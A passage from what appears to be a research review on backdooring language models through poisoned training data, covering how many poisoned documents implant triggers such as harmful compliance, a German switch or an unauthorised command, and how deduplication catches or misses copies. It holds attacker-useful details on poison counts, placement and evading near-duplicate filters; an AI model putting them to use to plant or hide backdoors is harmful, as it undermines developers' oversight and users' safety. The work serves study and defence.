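Their basic case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If clean examples never use a certain direction in the space of inputs, the weight along that direction affects no clean prediction, and clean examples never pull it back. A single poisoned example can then be enough to set it. The poisoned example has to be strong, meaning that it lies far out along its direction. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the backdoor works with high probability if this strength r satisfies

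r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of training examples, R is an upper limit on their length as vectors, and C sets how heavily training penalises errors. The important term, τ, limits how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned direction. If τ is zero, the condition becomes r > 1/√C, so adding clean examples does not raise the required strength of the poison. If τ is above zero, the required strength eventually grows in proportion to n.

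The proof extends to ReLU networks, a basic kind of neural network, under further assumptions, but its setting is still very different from a language model. A phrase in a document can't be made a thousand times "stronger" the way a vector can be lengthened. The theorem also allows a single poisoned example to succeed, whereas 100 documents failed in real pretraining. It explains how the amount of clean data could become irrelevant, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed should be between 100 and 250.

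Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different mechanism, which they present as consistent with the near-constant count. They compare a linear classifier with a neuron that can also learn a new feature, the square of the input's position along one direction. Let π be the poisoned fraction of one class of training examples and α the strength of the trigger. In the linear model, the poison shifts the output for a triggered input by an amount proportional to πα². The neuron that learns a feature turns it into a detector for the trigger, and the shift becomes proportional to πα⁴. To keep the same success rate as the poisoned fraction shrinks, the attacker therefore needs

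- α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear model
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the model that learns a feature.

The poisoned fraction fell about 22-fold between the 600M and 13B models. By these formulas, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong in the linear case and 2.2 times as strong with feature learning. Experiments on synthetic data and three sets of small images gave slopes close to the predicted ones.

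This helps explain why small fractions of poisoned data are more dangerous than linear theory suggests, but it doesn't imply that an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size. If α stays fixed in the formulas, success depends only on π, so the attacker would again need a fixed percentage of the data. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a model trained to its optimum, and Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples for future work.

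The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about clean data. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean inputs vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so some clean data always counteract the poison. Their formula measures the trigger relative to this variation, and the required α shrinks towards zero as the variation does. In both theories, a backdoor needs less poison when clean data vary less in the trigger's direction. A made-up phrase, unlike an everyday word, almost never appears in clean web text, so the near-constant count may partly depend on the triggers being rare.

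The effect of poisoning without a rare trigger seems to follow the poison rate more closely. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the planted text promoted one entity over another, and ordinary web text may discuss the same entities. The 65-million-parameter base model's preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually, without the sudden jump seen in the gibberish runs. This contrast is only suggestive, because the model was tiny and the experiment wasn't designed to separate count from rate.

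General damage to a model also depends on the poison rate. Halder and colleagues measured how much poison raises perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was approximately C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a varied with model size and training time. They used higher rates than backdoor studies do and didn't measure attack success. Poison can therefore implant a backdoor at a rate far too low to cause noticeable damage elsewhere.

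In one case, extra clean data made a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to prompts that all included the name "Michael". The lists contained no German, and the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists from prompts without that name, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

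Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the name and the task always occurring together in the poisoned data, so the model can't learn which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name show the model that the task alone doesn't call for German. However much clean data they added, they still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Their experiment used fine-tuning and an unusual kind of poison, so it can't by itself explain the 250-document result. But pretraining data also contain a vast amount of text without the trigger, and some of it may help the model tie the behaviour to the trigger alone.

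### Where 250 documents were not enough

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 72 runs. The closest comparison is a small set of runs with fixed document counts in Hu and colleagues' work on the command-line assistant. These runs trained 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, roughly the compute-optimal amounts.

With 250 poisoned documents, none of the three model sizes produced the planted command after post-training. These documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish runs, but that can't fully explain the result. Even with 2,500 of them, which together contained more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish runs, the 0.6B and 1.7B models produced the command on at most 0.2% of prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt.

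Results at 50,000 documents, with a rare string as the trigger, were erratic:

| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate | Pass@32 ASR after SFT | Pass@32 ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 30.1% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The three models had different results, although they should have been similar if the count alone decided success. The 0.6B model also didn't have the strongest backdoor, as it should have if the rate decided it. But each row of the table is a single training run, and results for this backdoor vary widely between seeds. The 1.7B result may be a lucky run, so the table is poor evidence against a near-constant count for this behaviour.

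It is much better evidence that 250 is not a general figure for backdoors. A model that has to produce gibberish can succeed with almost any string of tokens, whereas the assistant had to produce one particular command, in a conversation format that it learned only later. Souly and colleagues suggest that more complex behaviours may need more data, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or get past safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues could measure the behaviour properly only after an SFT stage that included safety examples. A zero result at that stage could mean that the model never learned the backdoor, or that it learned the backdoor and then lost it.

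The gibberish experiments were also limited in scale. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. The ratio of data to parameters was also fairly low. The runs on double data reached about 40 tokens per parameter, and Pythia 6.9B's full pretraining comes to about 43, but developers often train small models on far more. If the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, this extra text should make little difference, but these experiments did not test that.

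The 250-document figure is also an implanting number only, because Souly and colleagues measured it in base models, without safety fine-tuning.

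## How many examples implant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and what mixing changes

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can train many models on different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. In the experiments below, implanting a backdoor takes from about 20 to 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data explains little of that range, while the target behaviour, the learning rate and the order of the examples seem to explain much more.

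### About 100 examples, seen ten times

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate of about 100 poisoned examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5, an older family of language models, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. In five of them, they planted examples that mentioned James Bond, to teach the model that any text about him is positive. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts about Bond as positive, across thirteen tasks that were not in the training data.

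Those poisoned examples had the wrong labels. Wan and colleagues also tried correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would be less likely to notice. The rate was 55.6% with 100 of these and 77.6% with 400.

The model trained on each example ten times, so 100 poisoned examples gave 1,000 exposures. After two passes over the data, the wrongly labelled examples produced a rate of 21.4%. Ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate produced 29.9%. The dataset contained 100 poisoned examples each time, so that count means little without the training settings.

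In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task, such as summarising or answering questions, whenever the trigger appeared. Their training set covered 756 tasks. They also fixed the number of poisoned examples at 756, and spread them over as few as 2 or as many as 72 of the tasks. They measured how far the model's average score on unseen tasks fell when they inserted the trigger.

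| Tasks containing poisoned examples | Fall in score, in points |
|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 8.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |

The unpoisoned model lost some points because inserting the trigger changes the text and can make the original answer wrong. Beyond that loss, 756 poisoned examples had almost no effect when they came from two tasks, but a large and consistent effect when they came from 36. A model trained on the trigger in only two tasks can learn how to respond to it in those two, but its training data doesn't connect the trigger to any others. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how varied they are.

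Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. In the Bond experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model. In the experiment that aimed to make models fail at any task, the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points and an 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0.

### A hundred times as much clean data

These experiments changed the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data around them, so they can't show whether the count or the rate matters. Souly and colleagues varied both the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already refuses harmful requests, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples trained it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For each poisoned example, the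 researchers added a harmful request without the trigger, answered by a refusal, and they filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions.

The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the dataset size a hundredfold made little difference. The models still behaved normally on most prompts without the trigger or with a similar but incorrect one.

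The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo, a proprietary model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it reliably gave harmful answers. Souly and colleagues could not determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

They also taught GPT-3.5 the switch from English to German, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At every dataset size, ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. Most settings had two or three runs, and many on the largest dataset had only one, so small differences between dataset sizes could be noise.

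The German experiment is unusually easy to interpret because the batch size was one and the model made a single pass over the data, so 50 poisoned examples meant 50 exposures and 50 separate updates. In most other experiments, the numbers of poisoned examples, exposures and updates differ.

All of these numbers are for implanting a backdoor. The Llama datasets did contain refusals, but the model trained on them alongside the poisoned examples, so the attack success rate after mixed training doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive clean safety training later.

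### What the fitted curves can tell us

Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results with a formula,

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example makes 0.86^β 14% smaller. As that exponent approaches zero, n raised to it approaches 1 whatever the value of n, so the size of the dataset stops mattering. The formula gives these values:

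| Poisoned examples (β) | ASR at n = 1,000 | ASR at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

Adding clean data noticeably weakens the backdoor when there are 10 or 20 poisoned examples, but hardly at all when there are 50. Solving the formula for β shows that when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only 3.4 more poisoned examples to keep the same ASR, whatever that ASR is. The required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

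The curve is less reliable for exact values. It cannot rise above 86%, but one Llama model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, had an ASR of 96%.

The formula for the German switch in GPT-3.5 has a bigger problem:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

The formula reaches 80% at about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000, well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding could account for much of the gap, because the 0.9 is given to only one decimal place. A value of 0.94 would raise the two results to about 54 and 63. The formula can show that the number of examples an attacker needs depends only weakly on the size of the dataset, but it is too sensitive to rounding to give a reliable estimate of that number.

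### Learning rate

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than clean data did. Souly and colleagues repeated the German experiment on 1,000 examples while varying the learning-rate multiplier, a setting in OpenAI's service, from 1 to 16. To reach an ASR above 80%, the model needed 90 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 1 and 20 at a multiplier of 16. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

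It makes sense that larger updates teach the backdoor in fewer examples, but the number needed doesn't fall in proportion to the increase in learning rate. A sixteenfold increase reduced the number from 90 to 20, whereas a proportional reduction would have left about 6. We therefore can't convert a threshold from one learning rate to another by assuming that the learning rate times the number of examples stays constant.

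### Mixed throughout, all first or all last

The position of the poisoned examples in the training data also matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the poisoned examples and their matching refusals scattered at random, placed together at the start, or placed together at the end. Scattering them was the most effective way to implant the backdoor. Placing them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples. Placing them at the start mostly failed, because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor.

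Scattering the poisoned examples probably helps partly because it spreads them over more updates. Each batch held 32 examples, so 20 poisoned examples and their 20 refusals, placed together, fit into two batches and produce two updates. Scattered through a dataset of 10,000, the same 20 poisoned examples would fall into about 19 batches. When 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals are placed together, they produce about seven updates, which seems to be enough.

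One result doesn't fit this explanation. Twenty poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came first, but not when they came last. This is surprising because poison at the start has to survive all the clean training that follows. The number of updates was the same in both cases and the learning rate was constant, so neither can explain the difference.

Souly and colleagues infer that the clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn but does not completely remove one the model has already learned. In support, they found that implanting the backdoor at the end took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 examples of fine-tuning than after 10,000. They say they have no good explanation for this. In their Pythia experiments, by contrast, four times as much earlier pretraining made no visible difference to how quickly the model learned the German switch. The effect may be specific to that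 fine-tuning data, and so far it has been shown in only one model.

Poisoned examples placed late in training are effective only if the model's updates are still large when training reaches them. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily until the end of training, scattered poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became ineffective because the updates were so small by then.

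### A backdoor taught with one harmless word

Training data without harmful text can implant a backdoor for harmful answers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The answer in every poisoned example was the single word "Sure". They then tested the models on harmful requests that the original models had refused.

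The share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50. The share that went on to give harmful content levelled off at 60–80% beyond about 50 examples. Neither threshold changed much with the size of the dataset or the model, but each result is a median of three runs on 100 test prompts, so a modest shift could have gone unnoticed.

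GPT-3.5 learned to answer "Sure" after about 50 poisoned examples, but it stopped there without adding anything harmful. Tan and colleagues tried up to 400 examples, and no number they tested implanted harmful compliance. Counting every "Sure" as a success would therefore give an attack success rate near 100%, while counting only harmful content would give a rate of almost zero.

The type of prompt in the poisoned examples also mattered. In the main experiments, these prompts were harmful requests, like the test prompts. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful prompts from the fine-tuning data, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they answered "Sure" nearly every time. The 1-billion-parameter Llama then gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. A likely reason is that the model had never seen the trigger with harmful requests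 and had to generalize to them, much as Wan and colleagues' model had to generalize to new tasks.

### From 20 examples to 1,000

Newer experiments have found thresholds both well below and well above 50. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set called an adapter. The study covered every count from 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three adapters for each. Average ASR was 31% at 15 examples, 73% at 20 and above 90% at the top of the range.

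Results varied most at intermediate numbers of poisoned examples. At 22, some random selections produced an effective backdoor and others didn't. The study attributes this to the choice of examples, though three adapters per count are few for separating the effect of selection from ordinary variation between runs. Anyone relying on a single run just below a threshold can still badly misjudge the danger, since nine more examples took this backdoor from weak to nearly complete.

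At the other end of the range, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed roughly 1,000 poisoned examples to implant a backdoor, which they counted as implanted if ASR reached 90%. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to add an unauthorised command to its normal work once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

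No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the outcome was partly luck. Four runs with the same mixture finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell the failed backdoor from the nearly perfect one.

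No experiment has isolated why this backdoor needed so much more poison than a switch to German. One possible reason is that every example contained a year, so the model had to learn that one particular year mattered, whereas a made-up phrase stands out on its own. Another is that the model had to produce an exact command alongside the correct one. Hu and colleagues' command-line assistant also needed far more planted text than the models that produced gibberish. Differences in learning rate and batch size could explain part of the gap too.

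Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their experiment supports this only over a narrow range, because the amount of clean data varied fourfold and poisoned examples made up at least 19% of the dataset in every successful run. The evidence that the amount of clean data matters little at poisoning rates below 1% comes mainly from Souly and colleagues.

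### What clean data do change

Clean data can affect how specific a backdoor is to its trigger even when it doesn't affect whether the model learns the backdoor. In 36 of the successful runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In 31 of those, the model produced the unauthorised command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. In the other 27 successful runs, poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, and only 7 of the models stayed within that 2% limit. The other 20 produced the command more often without the trigger, which makes them much easier to catch in ordinary testing.

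Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-3.5. With 1,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger. With 2,500 examples and the same amount of poison, the rate fell close to zero.

In the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues, the backdoor appeared only after they added clean lists. Additional training can't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

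Clarke and colleagues also fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was zero when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and zero again when all of them were. In this experiment, a test that trained only on the poisoned lists would have made them look harmless.

The German rate depends on the kind of clean data. It fell to zero when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. Replacing half lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers to the instructions came from. Unrelated text doesn't show the model that the number task, by itself, should be answered in English.

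The effect also appeared when the poisoned examples contained visible hints of the target behaviour. Clarke and colleagues taught models archaic bird names in prompts that mentioned Michael, then checked whether the models answered other questions as if they lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of answers to Michael took on this 19th-century persona. When they added 20,000 modern bird names in prompts that mentioned other users, the rate rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another.

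They express their explanation as a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that transfers to triggered prompts is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change as if it were extra clean data, with a imaginary examples showing the task alone and c showing the trigger alone. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, so without clean data the model links the behaviour to the task. For illustration they set a = 50 and c = 1,500, which gives these results:

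| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated (q = 0) | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 of the same kind (q = 1) | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 of the same kind (q = 1) | 25% |

Clean data shrink the last term of the denominator but not c/nₚ, so adding them can't make up for too few poisoned examples. In the experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't predict two other results. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the German behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. And when there was less than one poisoned list per batch on average, adding clean lists weakened the backdoor.

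This may help explain why clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their Llama datasets contained a refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, and the clean part of their German datasets consisted of ordinary questions answered in English. The models therefore always had plenty of examples of how to behave without the trigger. In the regression model, adding more such examples when there are already many barely changes L.

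### Count, rate or step size

Suppose an auditor finds 60 poisoned examples scattered through a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000. The count is a better warning than the rate, which looks negligible at 0.12%, because 60 is within the range that gave GPT-3.5 its German switch on datasets both smaller and larger than this one. The count is still a weak guide for a behaviour like the unauthorised command in Qwen3-4B, which did not appear in any run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

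The poisoning rate is more useful when the auditor wants to know how the model will behave without the trigger. If the 60 examples sat in a dataset of 100, with only 40 clean ones, the model might show the target behaviour on ordinary prompts, or learn to associate it with the task instead of the trigger. The overall rate can still mislead, because clean examples of a different kind lower it without teaching the model how to respond to prompts that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger.

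Neither figure accounts for the size and number of the updates. In the German experiment on GPT-3.5, the model needed 20 examples at the highest learning rate, but even 60 would have been too few for an ASR of 80% at the lowest. If the poisoned examples are grouped in large batches, the number of separate updates is probably a better measure than the number of examples. None of these experiments gives a formula combining poison count, learning rate, batch size and repeated passes, so an auditor who knows the developer's settings should look for a measurement made under similar ones.

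## Exact copies, varied documents and deduplication

Souly and colleagues implanted their gibberish backdoor with 250 different documents, each of which appeared once. An auditor who searches a real corpus might find one planted page that appears 250 times, or 50 planted pages in a corpus that the developer will train on five times. The model is trained on the trigger 250 times in each case, but it may not learn the same thing.

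A model may memorise a copied page. An extra pass over the data, or epoch, also repeats the page word for word, but it repeats the clean text too, so the poison rate doesn't change. Varied documents repeat only the association between the trigger and the target behaviour. Memorising one of them doesn't help the model predict the next, so the association is the main thing it can learn from one document and use on another.

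Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, can reduce 250 exact copies of a poisoned document to one, but it leaves 250 varied documents in place. It also doesn't change the number of passes over the training data.

### Copies and verbatim recall

Most of the evidence on repeated text comes from research on memorisation, where a model reproduces passages from its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, sampled text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared. The models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If this follows a power law, the rate grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies.

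Much of the steepness could come from the measure itself, so the result doesn't mean that ten copies of a poisoned document are 1,000 times as effective as one. A hundred characters of English is about 25 tokens, and the model has to get every one of them right. If ten copies raised the probability of each correct token from 50% to 66%, the probability of the whole sequence would rise by a factor of 1.32²⁵, or about 1,000. Switching to German doesn't require a long sequence of exact tokens, so there is no reason to expect the attack success rate for that backdoor to rise as steeply.

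Kandpal and colleagues also relied on repeats already in the data. Text that recurs across the web is often boilerplate, which is easy to predict anyway. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, point out that such studies can't easily separate the effect of repetition from that of simplicity. They therefore inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data and randomly chose how often each text would appear, from 0 to 256 times.

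More copies still led to stronger memorisation in their 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. In an 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to noticeably raise the probability the model assigned to it, but word-for-word reproduction began to increase only at 16 copies.

Later copies also change the model less. When a model trains on the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct next token, each update raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 1% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Once the model predicts a document well, another copy barely changes its parameters, even if it has learned to predict the target behaviour only in that document. A new document with the same association can still contain tokens the model predicts poorly, and so produce a sizeable update.

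Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that heavy repetition has a limited effect on general performance too. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens in every run, but ranged from a large pool repeated a few times to a small pool repeated many times. Performance on unseen text suffered most between these extremes. The worst case for the 344M model was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times, which left it no better than a model trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the compute. Repeating a smaller pool more times generally did less damage.

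Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats. The 34-million-parameter model reached it at about 1,400 repeats. The fitted formula would give four or five repeats for a 13-billion-parameter model, but it also gives less than one repeat above roughly 60 billion parameters, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues don't treat the formula as an exact prediction for very large models.

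Developers can't count on this damage to reveal planted copies. The repeated text in the 344M runs came to about 690 million tokens, whereas 250 copies of a 1,680-token document come to 420,000.

### Several passes over the same data

Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes over the data made a 117M model regenerate training sequences about three times as often, regardless of how many copies the data contained. Under the cubic relationship, doubling the copies of one sequence would make the model regenerate it eight times as often. These figures come from different comparisons, so the gap is only suggestive. A smaller effect from extra passes would make sense, because a second pass doubles the model's exposure to all the competing text as well as to the sequence.

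Repeated passes can strengthen a backdoor too. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 100 poisoned examples and found a much larger effect after ten passes than after two. But they didn't train a model on 1,000 different poisoned examples seen once each, so we can't tell whether repeating 100 examples ten times produces a weaker backdoor.

This matters more as developers run short of new high-quality text and reuse what they have. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to about four passes over a whole corpus barely reduced performance. Four passes would turn 63 planted documents into 252 exposures. Those 63 documents might then be enough for the gibberish backdoor if success depends on the number of exposures, but might be far too few if it depends on the number of distinct documents.

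### Why a larger corpus might weaken memories but not a backdoor

Wei and colleagues trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts in both corpora. For the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on the larger corpus had memorised less on nearly every test. They conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to corpus size, and recommend diluting sensitive data with more text.

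This seems to conflict with the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor is nearly constant. Souly and colleagues also compared fixed numbers of exposures in corpora of different sizes, but saw no clear sign that larger corpora diluted the poison's effect.

Model size could explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size, but in the main gibberish comparison larger models were trained on more data, and their faster learning could have hidden the dilution. The 8B Hubble models did memorise text after fewer copies than the 1B ones. But the gibberish runs at fixed model size showed no obvious dilution either, and their fourfold range of data wasn't much narrower than Hubble's fivefold range.

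The gaps between exposures also differed. In the fixed-size gibberish runs with 250 documents, the poisoned documents were on average 24 million to 320 million tokens apart. In the Hubble corpora, even the texts with 256 copies appeared only once every 390 million or 2 billion tokens. If a model forgets slowly, it may forget little over a short gap but much more over a long one.

The Hubble models do forget. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1B model had not retained them. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, it retained more of them than a model trained on them throughout. The 13B gibberish model fits this explanation less well, because its backdoor grew despite gaps of about a billion tokens, although that model was larger than any Hubble model.

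The most important difference is probably what the model has to learn. To recall an invented biography, it has to store a particular birth date, email address and random identifier. Clean text contains many sentences of the same form with other details, and each can pull the model's predictions away from the inserted ones. To learn a gibberish backdoor, the model only has to produce gibberish after a trigger that almost never appears in clean text. If so, extra clean text would interfere with the biography but not with the backdoor. Testing this would require planting both in the same small and large corpora.

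Neither study measured dilution precisely. If only relative frequency mattered, 256 copies in 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as 51 copies in 100 billion. The study of copies used two corpus sizes and increased the number of copies fourfold at each step, so it tested this only roughly. The gibberish doses were also too widely spaced to rule out mild dilution. Adding clean text is a sensible precaution for private data, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent a backdoor.

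### What near duplicates are worth

Planted pages may also be near duplicates, which differ slightly from one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such text adds to memorisation. They continued the pretraining of four small open models on data that contained 100-token test passages, then checked how well the models' token probabilities distinguished passages they had trained on from passages they hadn't. They repeated this with different numbers of exact copies so that they could express the effect of near duplicates in exact copies. If ten near duplicates had the same effect as six exact copies, each near duplicate counted as 0.6 of a copy.

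| Change to the 100-token passage | Value, where an exact copy is 1 |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases by GPT-4o kept an average of 73 of the original 100 tokens and had 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy, while paraphrases by a Llama model kept 37 and had 0.13 times the effect. Paraphrases may act more like exact copies in larger models. Shilov and colleagues note that their models' small size may have affected their result, and Chudnovsky and colleagues cite work arguing that the effect of repeated meaning changes with scale.

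These values can't be used to convert varied poisoned documents into an equivalent number of exact copies, because they measure how well a model remembers one particular passage. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues had little in common beyond the trigger and a run of random tokens, so each would have counted for almost nothing as a copy of another. Together they still produced a backdoor. A backdoor also has to work on prompts the model has never seen, and remembering a passage doesn't guarantee that.

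Wei and colleagues tested something closer to this by training other models on paraphrases of the invented biographies, then giving them only a person's name and asking for a personal detail. When the biographies had appeared many times, the 8B model trained on paraphrases answered more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. Varied wording seems to have made the fact easier to retrieve in a new context. This fits the results of Wan and colleagues, whose poisoned examples worked on new tasks only when the examples came from many different tasks.

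Variety doesn't always help, though. Training on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, didn't enable the models to answer the original questions. Copies can even lower accuracy when the format changes. Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice versions of items from WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and then tested the model on the same items as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

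### How deduplication finds repeated text

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, described two methods, one for exact matches and one for near duplicates. These four sentences show how they work:

- Original: "the alder street bakery is closed on mondays but opens early on sundays"
- Exact copy: the same 13 words
- Near duplicate: the same sentence with "saturdays" in place of "sundays"
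- Varied text: "my sister found the alder street bakery shut when she called last monday"

Exact matching finds long runs of identical text. The program joins all documents into one string, lists the text from each position to the end of the string, and sorts that list alphabetically. Entries that begin with the same words are then next to each other, so the program can find repeated passages by comparing neighbours instead of checking every pair of documents. If two passages share a long enough run, the program deletes that run from one of them.

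Lee and colleagues set the minimum at 50 tokens. With a minimum of eight words for the bakery sentences, the program finds both the exact copy, which matches the original on 13 words, and the near duplicate, which matches it on 12. The program keeps the varied sentence because it shares only the four words "the alder street bakery" with the original.

Real near duplicates often escape exact matching. Two machine-written travel advertisements may differ in a city, a date or a price every few words, which leaves no run of 50 identical tokens. A method called MinHash compares whole documents instead:

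1. Cut each document into overlapping groups of words. Lee and colleagues used groups of five tokens, but three words are enough for the bakery sentences. The original gives 11 groups, beginning with "the alder street" and "alder street bakery".
2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of groups they share, divided by the number of different groups in both together. This is the Jaccard index, s.
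3. Estimate s without comparing every pair, since a dataset of 360 million documents has about 65 quadrillion pairs. The program gives every group a pseudo-random number and records the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s, because the smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any of their groups and the documents agree only if they share that group.
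4. Repeat this with other numberings to give each document a long signature. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 values, which their formula treats as 450 blocks of 20. Two documents become a possible match if all 20 values agree in at least one block.
5. Compare the possible matches directly, and treat a pair as duplicates if the edits needed to turn one into the other amount to less than 20% of the longer document's length.

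All 20 values in a block agree with probability s²⁰, so the chance of a possible match is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

That is 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and 0.04% when it is 0.5. The bakery sentences give these results:

| Compared with the original | Longest shared run | Shared groups | s | Chance of a possible match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 13 words | 11 of 11 | 1.00 | 100% |
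| Near duplicate | 12 words | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | Over 99.9% |
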